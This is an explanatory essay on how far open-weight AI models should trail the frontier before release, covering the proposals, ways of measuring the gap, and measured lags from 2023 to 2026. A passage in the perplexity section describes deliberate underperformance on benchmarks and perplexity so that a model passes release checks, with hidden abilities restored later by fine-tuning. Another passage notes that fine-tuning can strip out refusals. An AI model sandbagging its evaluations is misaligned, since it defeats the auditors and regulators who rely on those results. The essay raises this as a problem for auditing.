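# How far behind the frontier open-weight AI models should be released

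## The proposal to release open weights only behind the frontier

A trailing-frontier policy allows a developer to publish an AI model's weights only once the model has fallen a set distance behind the frontier, meaning the most capable systems of the day. The policy is meant to limit misuse. If a new model turns out to help people break into computers or make a pathogen, the delay gives others some time to discover this and prepare before anyone can download a copy. Since 2023, several people who work on AI have suggested a distance of one or two years.

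### Weights, and what happens when a developer publishes them

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Small models have a few billion weights, and large ones have hundreds of billions or more. The developer starts with random weights and adjusts them, using a huge amount of text, until the predictions are good. For a leading model, this takes a huge data centre and a lot of money. Anyone who has the weights can run the finished model, which takes far less computing power and money.

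Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on computers that its developer chooses, and outsiders reach it only through an interface the developer controls, such as a chat website. The developer can therefore read incoming requests, refuse some of them, ban a customer, or change the model overnight. Developers have none of these controls over a copy of an open-weight model on someone else's machine. The person with the copy can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a fairly small set of new examples. A hospital might use fine-tuning to adapt a model to its own records, but someone could also use it to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

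Grok 2 is an example of how a company publishes a model's weights. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained and used the model in 2024, then put the weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, in August 2025. The download page, xAI's *Grok 2*, lists 42 files totaling about 500 gigabytes and specifies eight graphics processors with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each. That is too much hardware for most homes, but a small company could easily afford it.

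People often call such a release "open source", but a full open-source release also includes the source code and training data, as Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* explains. The European Open Source AI Index, in its entry *Grok 2*, lists published weights for the model but no training code and no information about the data. The distinction hardly matters for misuse, because the model's capabilities come from its weights.

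Publication is also irreversible. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, called it "a one-way door" in the company's podcast episode *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis* (2024). If a criminal abuses a closed model, the developer can cut off access. A developer who has published weights can delete the original page, but not other people's copies or the models they have made from them. Grok 2's page has shown 7,813 downloads in a single month, along with seven fine-tuned versions and ten that users had compressed to run on cheaper hardware. A licence does not change this much. xAI's licence bars anyone from using Grok 2 to train other large AI models and requires commercial users to follow the company's guidelines, as The Decoder reported in *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. Those terms give xAI a claim against a competitor who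 breaks them, but they do not let it recover the files and are unlikely to deter someone planning a crime.

Open release has considerable benefits to weigh against this. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, credits it with letting outsiders scrutinise models, speeding up progress and spreading control over AI among more people. Researchers who study how models work internally rely heavily on open weights because they need to look inside a model and change it. Small firms and universities get models they could never afford to train. In July 2026 the heads of Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta all argued publicly for open models. Benzinga's *Demis Hassabis Backs Jensen Huang's AI Vision* (2026) quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that they strengthen security and let countries run their own AI, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as saying that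 they prevent centralisation. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* accepts that openness has done substantial net good for most software and most AI so far, but argues that developers should not open some highly capable models of the near future, "at least not initially".

### Who proposed a lag, and on what terms

The word "initially" leaves room for delay, a middle course between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Thoughts on open source AI* (November 2023), by the AI safety researcher Sam Marks, gave the fullest early version of this idea. Marks asked readers to imagine a world in which the best open model is always two years behind the best closed one, which he called GPT-SoTA, for "state of the art". In this world, GPT-SoTA is deployed throughout the economy, where it detects and blocks attacks, and the open model is too weak to do serious harm without GPT-SoTA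 catching it. Open models would then not endanger people as long as they could trust GPT-SoTA.

The two-year delay matters because it keeps the defenders' tools well ahead of the attackers'. In Marks's picture, the delay helps only if somebody deploys the stronger model as a defence. That model also has to be trustworthy, which Marks assumes for the sake of the argument.

Marks then turned this picture into a procedure modeled on responsible disclosure in cryptography. Publishing a flaw in a widely used security scheme at once lets criminals exploit it, but keeping it secret leaves it in place for a criminal to find later. Under responsible disclosure, the researcher who finds the flaw tells the affected parties, allows a reasonable time for repairs, and then publishes. When Google broke SHA-1, a function that computers used to produce short fingerprints of files, it showed publicly that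 the attack worked but held back the details others would need to repeat it, giving people 90 days to stop using SHA-1.

For AI, Marks invented a company, Mesa, that wants to publish the weights of a model named camelidAI. The steps run as follows:

1. Evaluators look for serious new harms that camelidAI would make possible. They must have every tool that the eventual users will have, including fine-tuning and access to GPT-SoTA.
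2. They disclose what they find to the government, a monitoring body or the parties at risk. Marks left open which.
3. Mesa works with those parties until society can withstand everyone having camelidAI.
4. Some authority certifies this, and Mesa may publish.

If the evaluators find that camelidAI can write fraudulent emails tailored to each victim as well as a human expert, and in far greater numbers, a reliable detector for such emails has to be widely available before release. If the model can guide an amateur through making a new pathogen, including identifying DNA suppliers that do not check their customers, the authorities first have to shut those suppliers or make them screen their orders. A model that could turn rocks and air into a black hole would never be released. At the other extreme, Marks thought that Llama 2, Meta's open model of 2023, enabled no significant new harm, so Mesa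 could publish a model like it straight after evaluation.

The two-year gap illustrates the idea, but the actual rule depends on the state of society's defences. Marks departed from practice in cryptography by refusing to let Mesa set a deadline. If a defence takes ten years to build, Mesa waits ten years. Marks recognised that the parties responsible for fixing things could delay indefinitely while Mesa waited, and suggested that governments might fine them.

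An advantage of the scheme is that people can accept it even if they disagree about the danger. The rule amounts to "evaluate, then publish" if open models stay fairly harmless, and to a ban if they become catastrophic faster than anyone can build defences. Marks leaned towards guessing that it would amount to a ban, and endorsed the whole post only about 50 per cent. The main worry was that evaluators would miss harms, because there are few of them, there would be millions of users, and the world changes after release. An open model that is harmless alongside today's best closed model might be dangerous alongside next year's, and by then nobody can withdraw it. A commenter added that better fine-tuning and supporting software could also make an already published model dangerous. Another commenter doubted that anyone could certify "no novel harms" with so wide a scope, and expected that only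 companies as rich as Meta could afford to try. Marks replied that the rule would cover only models above some threshold of training computation, which spares small developers but doesn't address the doubt about whether certification is possible.

Marks conceded in a footnote that the risks of open models may resemble biological vulnerabilities more than software flaws. Software flaws can usually be patched quickly, but biological vulnerabilities often cannot, which is one reason biosecurity researchers tend to discourage discussing them openly. If the risks of open models are similar, a disclosure period borrowed from software will be too short or irrelevant.

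Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, took up Marks's idea in a series of posts in July 2024. Ngo began from a strong presumption in favour of open source, given its record in software and its value to safety research. But in the long run, Ngo expected attack to outpace defence heavily as AI speeds up science, because people can harden infrastructure but cannot do much to protect the human body. Ngo worried less about terrorists than about a state such as North Korea becoming able to kill billions. Ideally, Ngo wrote, open models would lag "a year or two behind the frontier", so that the world could first evaluate and prepare for the large risks.

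Ngo thought open-weight models already trailed the frontier, and so proposed a mandate only if they looked likely to catch up. Developers would then have to wait through a disclosure period before releasing the weights, during which others could build the model into their defences, perhaps through an interface. Unlike Marks, Ngo wanted to fix the length of this period, fearing that red tape and special interests would otherwise extend it indefinitely.

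Hassabis gave the shortest version of the proposal in the August 2024 podcast, suggesting that laboratories might open only models about a year behind the frontier, which was roughly what Google was already doing. He said that openness in science is almost always good, but that general AI can serve harmful ends as readily as useful ones, so good scientists should have access to it without bad actors getting it too. He considered open release safe enough at the time, but expected it to become dangerous in two to four years, a window that opened in August 2026, or once systems could act more independently.

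Hassabis has since praised openness but kept the same reservation. In an interview with Axios (2025), Hassabis called Google a "huge proponent" of open source, then asked how to stop bad actors from repurposing it. According to Benzinga, in July 2026 Hassabis endorsed a post in which Huang called for open models at the frontier, which a one-year lag would rule out. But Hassabis endorsed a "strong and secure" open ecosystem with responsible standards for both open and closed models, so the endorsement does not settle whether Hassabis still favours the lag.

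Each of these figures describes the gap that existed when its author wrote. Marks said two years seemed about right for late 2023, since Llama 2 was slightly worse than a closed OpenAI model that was then 20 months old. Ngo proposed a year or two and called that the status quo. Hassabis suggested a year, which matched Google's practice. None of them based their figure on an estimate of how long defenders need, though the argument requires one.

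### The argument in premises

The three versions differ over what should end the delay. Underneath, they share one argument, and it has four premises.

1. Dangerous capabilities appear first in closed models.
2. The lag, meaning the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its appearance in an open-weight model, gives warning and time to respond.
3. Defenders use the time.
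4. No substitute arrives sooner. A substitute is another route to an equivalent capability, such as a rival's open model, stolen weights or independent development.

If all four hold, a developer who waits does less harm than one who publishes at the frontier.

The premises can fail separately, with different consequences. If the first fails, there is no stronger closed model to learn from. Marks allowed for this case: if open models overtake closed ones, no stronger defender exists, and the procedure becomes a ban on any open model that cannot itself reliably prevent the harms it causes. The second premise can fail even when closed models lead, if their developers do not look for the dangerous ability or do not tell anyone about it. If defenders do not use the extra time, the lag only postpones the harm, which is still worth something but much less than supporters hope for. If a substitute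 arrives early, the developer who waits has given up the benefits of openness without gaining any safety. Marks's procedure binds Mesa, but it does not stop a less cautious company in another country from releasing a similar model.

All four claims are empirical, and the following sections test each against the evidence. Even if all four are true, they do not determine how long the lag should be. That depends mostly on the third claim and on how quickly people can build a given defence.

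### What Google and xAI have done

Two companies have done something like a trailing release, though neither has committed to a rule. Google DeepMind, on its page *Gemma*, describes its Gemma models as lightweight open models built from the technology behind Gemini, its closed family. Google released Gemma 4 in four sizes on 2 April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026), the smallest has 2 billion parameters and runs on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card. The largest has 31 billion and ranked third among open models on the public leaderboard Arena.

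Gemma 4 shares its research base with Gemini 3, which Google had released less than five months earlier. Google trains smaller relatives of its current model and publishes those while the large one stays closed, rather than publishing a Gemini model after keeping it closed for a year. The gap between them therefore comes much more from size than from delay, and release dates alone don't show how large it is. The gap can also grow without any change to Gemma. On 30 September 2026, Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. From that day, Gemma 4 was further behind the best model Google had built than behind the best one the public could use.

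xAI's practice is closer to the plain meaning of a lag, because it publishes its own former flagships. It opened its first model, Grok-1, in March 2024, six days after Musk said it would. Grok 2 followed in August 2025, about a year after its launch. Musk announced that release under the name Grok 2.5 and added that Grok 3 would follow "in about 6 months". Grok 3 had come out in February 2025, so the promise implied another gap of about a year. Musk attached no safety condition to it. Dana Alomar, in *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk* (2025), read it as a commercial move, a way for xAI to challenge OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by appealing to developers and start-ups.

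xAI did not keep the promise. In February 2026, as the six months ran out, somebody asked Musk on X whether Grok 3 would be opened, and Musk answered "Yes", according to TechBriefly. No weights followed. It's FOSS, in *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source*, went through Musk's record of such announcements in the summer of 2026 and found no sign of Grok 3 on Hugging Face. The company, which SpaceX bought that February, had meanwhile published the code of a programming tool and of the algorithm that ranks posts on X, but neither of those is a language model's weights. In late November 2026 Grok-1 and Grok 2 were still the only Grok language models that outsiders could download. Grok 3 was by then 21 months old, and xAI had replaced it several times over.

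## Which frontier counts and how distance from it is measured

How far Grok 3 is behind the frontier depends on which model it is compared with and how distance is measured, so its age alone doesn't determine the gap. If a policy doesn't specify both, whether a release is legal could depend on how the policy is interpreted.

### Three frontiers

At any date, "the frontier" can refer to any of three models. The closed frontier is the most capable closed model that the public can use. The internal frontier is the most capable model that any developer has built, released or not. The open frontier is the most capable open-weight model.

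The open, closed and internal frontiers can be far apart. On 20 April 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored 151.6 on the Capabilities Index kept by the research group Epoch AI. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, a closed model that scored 159.4. If another company had wanted to publish the weights of a model exactly as good as Kimi K2.6 that week, its model would have been level with the open frontier and almost 8 points behind the closed one. It would probably have been further behind the internal frontier, because Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, which only about fifty vetted partners could use, according to Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling*.

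Under a one-year lag behind the closed frontier, the company could not have published, because the best closed model of a year earlier, OpenAI's o3, scored only 147.3. The company would have had to wait until about November 2026, a year after Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed Kimi K2.6's score. Yet anyone could already download Kimi K2.6 and get the same abilities. If the rule had measured from the open frontier, the company could have published at once.

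The open frontier shows what a criminal can already download, and the closed frontier shows what ordinary defenders can buy. The internal frontier gives the earliest sign of what is coming, but usually only the developer of the unreleased model can see it.

### Months, points, generations and computing power

Let F(t) be the capability of the frontier at date t. A rule with a lag of L months lets developers publish models up to F(t − L), the level the frontier had reached L months earlier. The capability gap is F(t) − F(t − L). If the frontier gains g points a month, the gap is about g × L.

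Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by about 4 months, or 8 points, on average. Dividing one by the other gives a pace of 2 points a month. If progress then doubled to 4 points a month, a rule in months and a rule in points would come apart:

| Rule | At 2 points a month | At 4 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lag of 4 months | Gap of 8 points | Gap of 16 points |
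| Fixed gap of 8 points | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 2 months |

A release rule can fix the lag in months, which gives defenders a set amount of time, or the gap in capability, which preserves the closed models' advantage. Most of the case for delay is about time, which favours measuring in months. But Marks's version of the case also needs a closed model strong enough to catch what the open one does, and that depends on the capability gap.

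The pace has changed this much before. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. A gap set in points before that date would have provided little more than half the intended time after it.

The pace of 2 points a month is only illustrative. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 in April 2026, so a gain of about 8 points took more than eight months. The mismatch arises mainly because Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up when its score is too close to the frontier model's to separate statistically. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the average lag grows from four months to six, and the implied pace falls to about 1.3 points a month. A legislator who wrote "8 points" into a rule to set a four-month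 lag might therefore get a lag of six or eight months.

The frontier also moves in steps, because it rises only when somebody releases a better model. The product g × L is therefore an average, and the true gap can grow by several points in a day.

Musk's promise to open Grok 3 suggests measuring distance in model generations, with a company publishing its previous model once the next one is established. This is easy to understand, but generations vary in size. On Epoch's figures, GPT-5.1 came three months after GPT-5 and scored no higher, while GPT-5.2 came four weeks after GPT-5.1 and scored 4 points higher. Companies also choose their own version numbers, so they could shorten the wait by calling a minor update a new generation.

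Training compute, the number of calculations used to make a model, has the advantage that a developer can know it before training begins, but it is a poor guide to ability because training methods keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 calculations, a figure it marks as speculative, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24. Kimi K2.5 came out six months later and scored slightly higher with about 1/86 of the compute. Closed frontier models don't always need enormous compute either. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 calculations each, and many took far less. A rule that applied only to models above that threshold would have missed some of the most capable models in the world.

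### How the Epoch index combines tests

AI researchers measure models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark cannot track the frontier for long, because models eventually get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, sets out the statistical model. Each AI model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is

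score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When a model's capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D), its expected score is 50 per cent. The score rises towards 100 per cent as capability increases, and it rises faster on benchmarks with greater steepness (a). A computer then searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results together. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models' results link their tests.

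The numbers on Epoch's scale have no natural meaning. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that the scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is therefore one twentieth of the distance between the two models.

A rule written in points on Epoch AI's index is hard to apply because the scores of old models change whenever Epoch refits the index to new results. In October 2025, Epoch described 7 points as similar to the distance between o3 and GPT-5. In the May 2026 data, the same two models are less than 3 points apart. A regulator would have to name an edition of the index and keep using it, even as its tests went out of date.

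Equal differences in points may not mean equal differences in ability either. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark data may show only that one model is better than another, not by how much. If so, nobody can tell whether 8 points in 2026 is as large a difference in ability as 8 points in 2024. This objection mostly doesn't apply to lags measured in months, because finding a lag requires knowing only which models are at least as good as which others and when each came out.

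Both units measure general ability on a single scale. This is a problem because two models with the same overall score can differ a lot in a single skill, and misuse usually depends on particular skills. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* fits four separate skills instead of one, partly because some tasks are trivial for people and hard for AI models.

### Looking back and looking ahead

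A lag in months can also be measured backward or forward. The backward-looking lag is the age of the closed model that an open model has just matched. The forward-looking lag is the time until an open model matches today's best closed model.

Published figures are nearly always backward-looking, because a forward-looking figure requires a forecast. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (June 2026) used an index run by the company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, so the backward-looking lag was 3.4 months. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60, and nobody could yet know how long an open model would take to reach that score.

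The two lags are equal only if open models improve at the pace closed models recently did. The backward-looking lag is roughly the gap divided by the closed models' past pace, and the forward-looking lag is the gap divided by the open models' future pace. For example, if the gap is 8 points and closed models had been gaining 2 points a month, the backward-looking lag is 4 months. Open models will reach today's closed frontier in 8 months if they gain 1 point a month, or in 2 months if they gain 4 points a month.

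Defenders need the forward-looking figure because, when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, they need to know how long they have before anyone can download a model with the same ability. A backward-looking average describes earlier abilities and leaves out every closed model that no open model has matched yet. A trailing-frontier policy would partly remove the uncertainty, because if every developer complied, nobody would release an open model with a new ability less than L months after that ability first appeared, and defenders would have at least L months of warning. The measured lags in the next section describe what happens without such a rule.

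### Jumps, hidden models and pauses

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is hard to fit into these definitions because it was a sudden jump. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months, and notes that people were especially alarmed by the model's ability to attack computer systems. The jump barely showed on other tests. According to Mentat, Mythos Preview scored 94.6 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which every frontier model scores between 91 and 95 per cent.

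A developer who measured distance by that science test would have concluded that Mythos Preview's rivals were level with it. A broad index is better, but it still mixes hacking with dozens of other skills. It can also overstate the distance, because an open-weight model trained mainly for hacking could have a modest overall score and still be close to the frontier in the one skill that matters. Defining F(t) separately for each dangerous ability, and starting each clock when that ability first appears, would fix this. That requires good tests of each ability, and far fewer models have been tested on those than on the public benchmarks.

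It is also unclear when the lag for Mythos Preview should start. In April the model was available to fifty vetted partners but not to the public, so it belonged to the internal frontier, and a lag counted from public release would not have begun. But if those partners included the people who maintain important software, defensive work could already begin. Counting from defenders' first access fits the purpose of the delay better, but someone then has to decide which partners count as defenders.

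Models that stay entirely inside a company are harder to deal with. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 reported that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. For a fixed lag, measuring from the internal frontier is more permissive than measuring from the closed frontier, because the internal frontier is at least as high on every date and so F(t − L) is at least as high too. With a four-month lag behind the internal frontier, a developer could in March 2027 publish the weights of a model as strong as Anthropic's November model, even if the public had never had access to one that capable. Defenders outside Anthropic would have had no warning unless the company had told them what the model could do.

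Outsiders also cannot check the internal frontier. Anthropic runs its own version of the Epoch index, with hundreds of mostly private tests, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the online reference entry *Epoch AI*. Without the power to test unreleased models, a regulator would have to trust the companies' figures.

A pause in releases creates the opposite difficulty. At the end of November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. A lag counted from public release does not begin for a model that is finished but unreleased. One company's pause has little effect on the closed frontier while its rivals keep releasing better models. If they all paused, F(t) would stay flat, and the limit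 on open models would depend heavily on whether the distance was set in months or in points. Under a four-month lag, developers could publish steadily stronger open models until the open frontier caught up with the closed one after four months. Under an 8-point gap, the limit would stop rising on the first day of the pause, so closed developers could hold back their open competitors by keeping new models private.

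*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that delays in deployment build up an overhang of capabilities that nobody outside the companies can use yet. When a pause ends and companies release these all at once, the closed frontier jumps. A rule that measures the lag in points would raise the limit on open models the same day, before defenders had done anything with the new closed models. A rule that measures it in months would still give defenders the full lag.

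### The dispute over perplexity

Given these problems, a measure that stays informative over time and does not depend on a choice of tests would be useful. One candidate is perplexity. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. The aim was to slow the frontier itself by having developers agree on limits that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. But a measure that places every company's models on one scale could also show how far an open model trails the frontier.

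Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

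OpenAI published perplexity figures for 13 of its models, using a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post from the evaluation group METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fixed gap of 0.022 would have meant a lag of a year in 2025, but only about seven weeks by mid-2026. Switching to perplexity therefore doesn't fix the weakness of rules written as gaps. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the faster decline may also be partly a measurement error, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts it.

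The main objection is that perplexity leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. This includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and its developer rewards success. Kaplan (2026) made this point for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included the company's own figures. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but saw serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. As *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the reply, companies would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and could use the time to find better ways to train.

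OpenAI's models show that perplexity can fail to reflect large differences in capability. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point difference is more than twice the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though Epoch AI puts those models 28 points apart. Judged by perplexity alone, an open-weight model close to the frontier of late 2025 could look as weak as GPT-4.

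Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, Epoch scores still rose about half as fast as they did at the open frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. Perplexity would therefore miss about half of the recent progress in open models, though Ivanov was unsure whether the same holds for closed ones.

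Pachocki acknowledged the omission. He also acknowledged that companies' figures are hard to compare, that perplexity does not measure what a model can do, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve the comparison problem with a shared set of texts, and they support limits on perplexity as one part of a wider scheme. They worry more about cheating. A very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to any text containing that letter. Subtler tricks may be harder to spot, so Larsen and colleagues want auditors who can read the training code and try to bring out hidden abilities.

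Cheating of this kind threatens a release rule more than it threatens ordinary comparisons between models. Companies normally want their models to look strong, but a company seeking permission to publish weights would want its model to look weak, and could make it do badly on benchmarks as well as on perplexity. Users could then restore the hidden abilities by fine-tuning the published copy. An auditor would therefore have to fine-tune the model and test it again before release.

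## How far open models have trailed closed ones, 2023 to 2026

Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Since early 2025, most estimates have put the best open models three to seven months behind the closed frontier, although tests with unpublished questions point to eight to ten months. A mandatory lag of one or two years would therefore now hold back all of the leading open models, rather than preserve the status quo as Ngo expected in 2024.

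### From GPT-4 to the first reasoning models

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about a year. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released that July, roughly matched GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI later counted DeepSeek-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as having caught up about two months before Llama 3.1 405B, because its index score of 125 was too close to GPT-4's 126 to distinguish the two.

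Estimates of how far Llama 3.1 405B trailed the frontier range from no lag to 16 months, depending on the comparison. On the same index, it was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, so Epoch AI treats the gap as closed until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found a lag of 71 days using an index from Artificial Analysis.

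All three figures can be right because closed models improved little in the year after GPT-4. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. When the best closed models barely improve, an open model that matches an old one also comes close to matching the newest.

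The frontier then advanced sharply in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek published the weights of a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Raschka counts R1 as having matched o1-preview, which gives a lag of 130 days. Cloutier and colleagues ran their own tests and found R1 still 12 points short, so they counted DeepSeek as having caught up only when it updated R1 in May 2025. That gives a lag of 8.5 months, twice as long as Raschka's.

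### General ability since 2025

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones on its index by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026, it estimated an average lag of four months for the year so far.

This rise is poor evidence that open models were falling further behind. Four months is well inside the earlier interval, and Epoch AI had also changed its method. The first time, it plotted the best open and best closed scores over time and measured the horizontal distance between the two curves at each score both had reached. The second time, it took the best open model available on each day and looked for the most recent date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better.

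"Significantly" is a lenient standard here. Epoch AI repeatedly redrew its benchmark scores at random and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in as few as 5 per cent of these recalculations.

Raschka instead measures the lag on the day each model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on that day. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

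By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, but another 29 days had passed, so it was 93 days behind. The lag grows like this until a better open model arrives, so an average over all days is longer than the average on release days. If a new open leader appears every three months, and each is two months behind on release, the lag climbs from two months to five before the next one appears and averages three and a half. Defenders lose their head start on the day the weights come out, so the release-day lag better measures how much warning they get.

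By Raschka's count, a four-month rule would have let DeepSeek publish R1 and Amazon publish Ergo when they did, but would have delayed Llama 3.1 405B, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. A one-year rule would have delayed all five.

Cloutier and colleagues ask how long open models take to match the first closed model of a new era. They divide the history of language models into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras. In the agentic era, models carry out long tasks with tools, such as writing and running code. They say most experts date this era from Claude Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 passed after 4.8 months. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each era. Their approach is useful to defenders, who want to know how long only closed models will have a new kind of ability. But the trend rests on three eras,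 and Cloutier and colleagues chose the models and benchmarks for each one partly by taste, so it is too weak a basis for expecting the next lag to be two or three months.

Open models trailed by slightly longer on a narrower test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, put them about seven months behind in September 2026 at reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

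### Longer lags on unpublished tests

Whether tests are public or private affects the measured gap more than any of these choices of method. In a mid-2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to see. The gap was the number of months between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each of a series of scores on a benchmark, usually five percentage points apart.

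A likely reason is that public scores make open models look better than they are. Test questions can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Developers can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble a well-known test. Epoch AI thinks open developers plausibly do more of this, and warns that its estimates of the lag may therefore be too short.

Z.ai said the coding ability of its model GLM-5.2 was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would have put it at most two months behind. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared the models on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which was already four months old.

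GLM-5.2 also scored 75 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, against 81 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench it scored 42 per cent, against 78 for GPT-5.5. The gap is wider on PortBench partly because the public test is easier, which leaves less room for a strong model to pull ahead. Contamination is therefore not the only possible explanation, but the comparison with Opus 4.6 is hard to explain without it if Z.ai's claim was accurate on public tests.

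Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can make a model perform slightly worse. Some closed developers have also had partial access to tests that count as private. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, after checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores. Across 15 benchmarks, most of them public, it found that GLM-5.2 performed as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

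| Published | Source | Method and sample | Lag | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Distance between open and closed curves on its index, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 months | 90% interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Daily comparison on its index, 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 4 months | 6 months if the open model must score higher |
| Mid-2026 | Comparison of 17 benchmarks | First models to pass each score, about 110 data points | 4–6 months public, 8–10 private | Some older scores come from developers |
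| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 against earlier models, 15 benchmarks | 6 months | One open model |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Time to match early agentic models, four benchmarks | 4.8 and 6 months | Two pairs of models |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly, 60 photos | About 7 months | Three pieces of furniture |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Release-day lag on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 175 days (Ergo) | No interval given |

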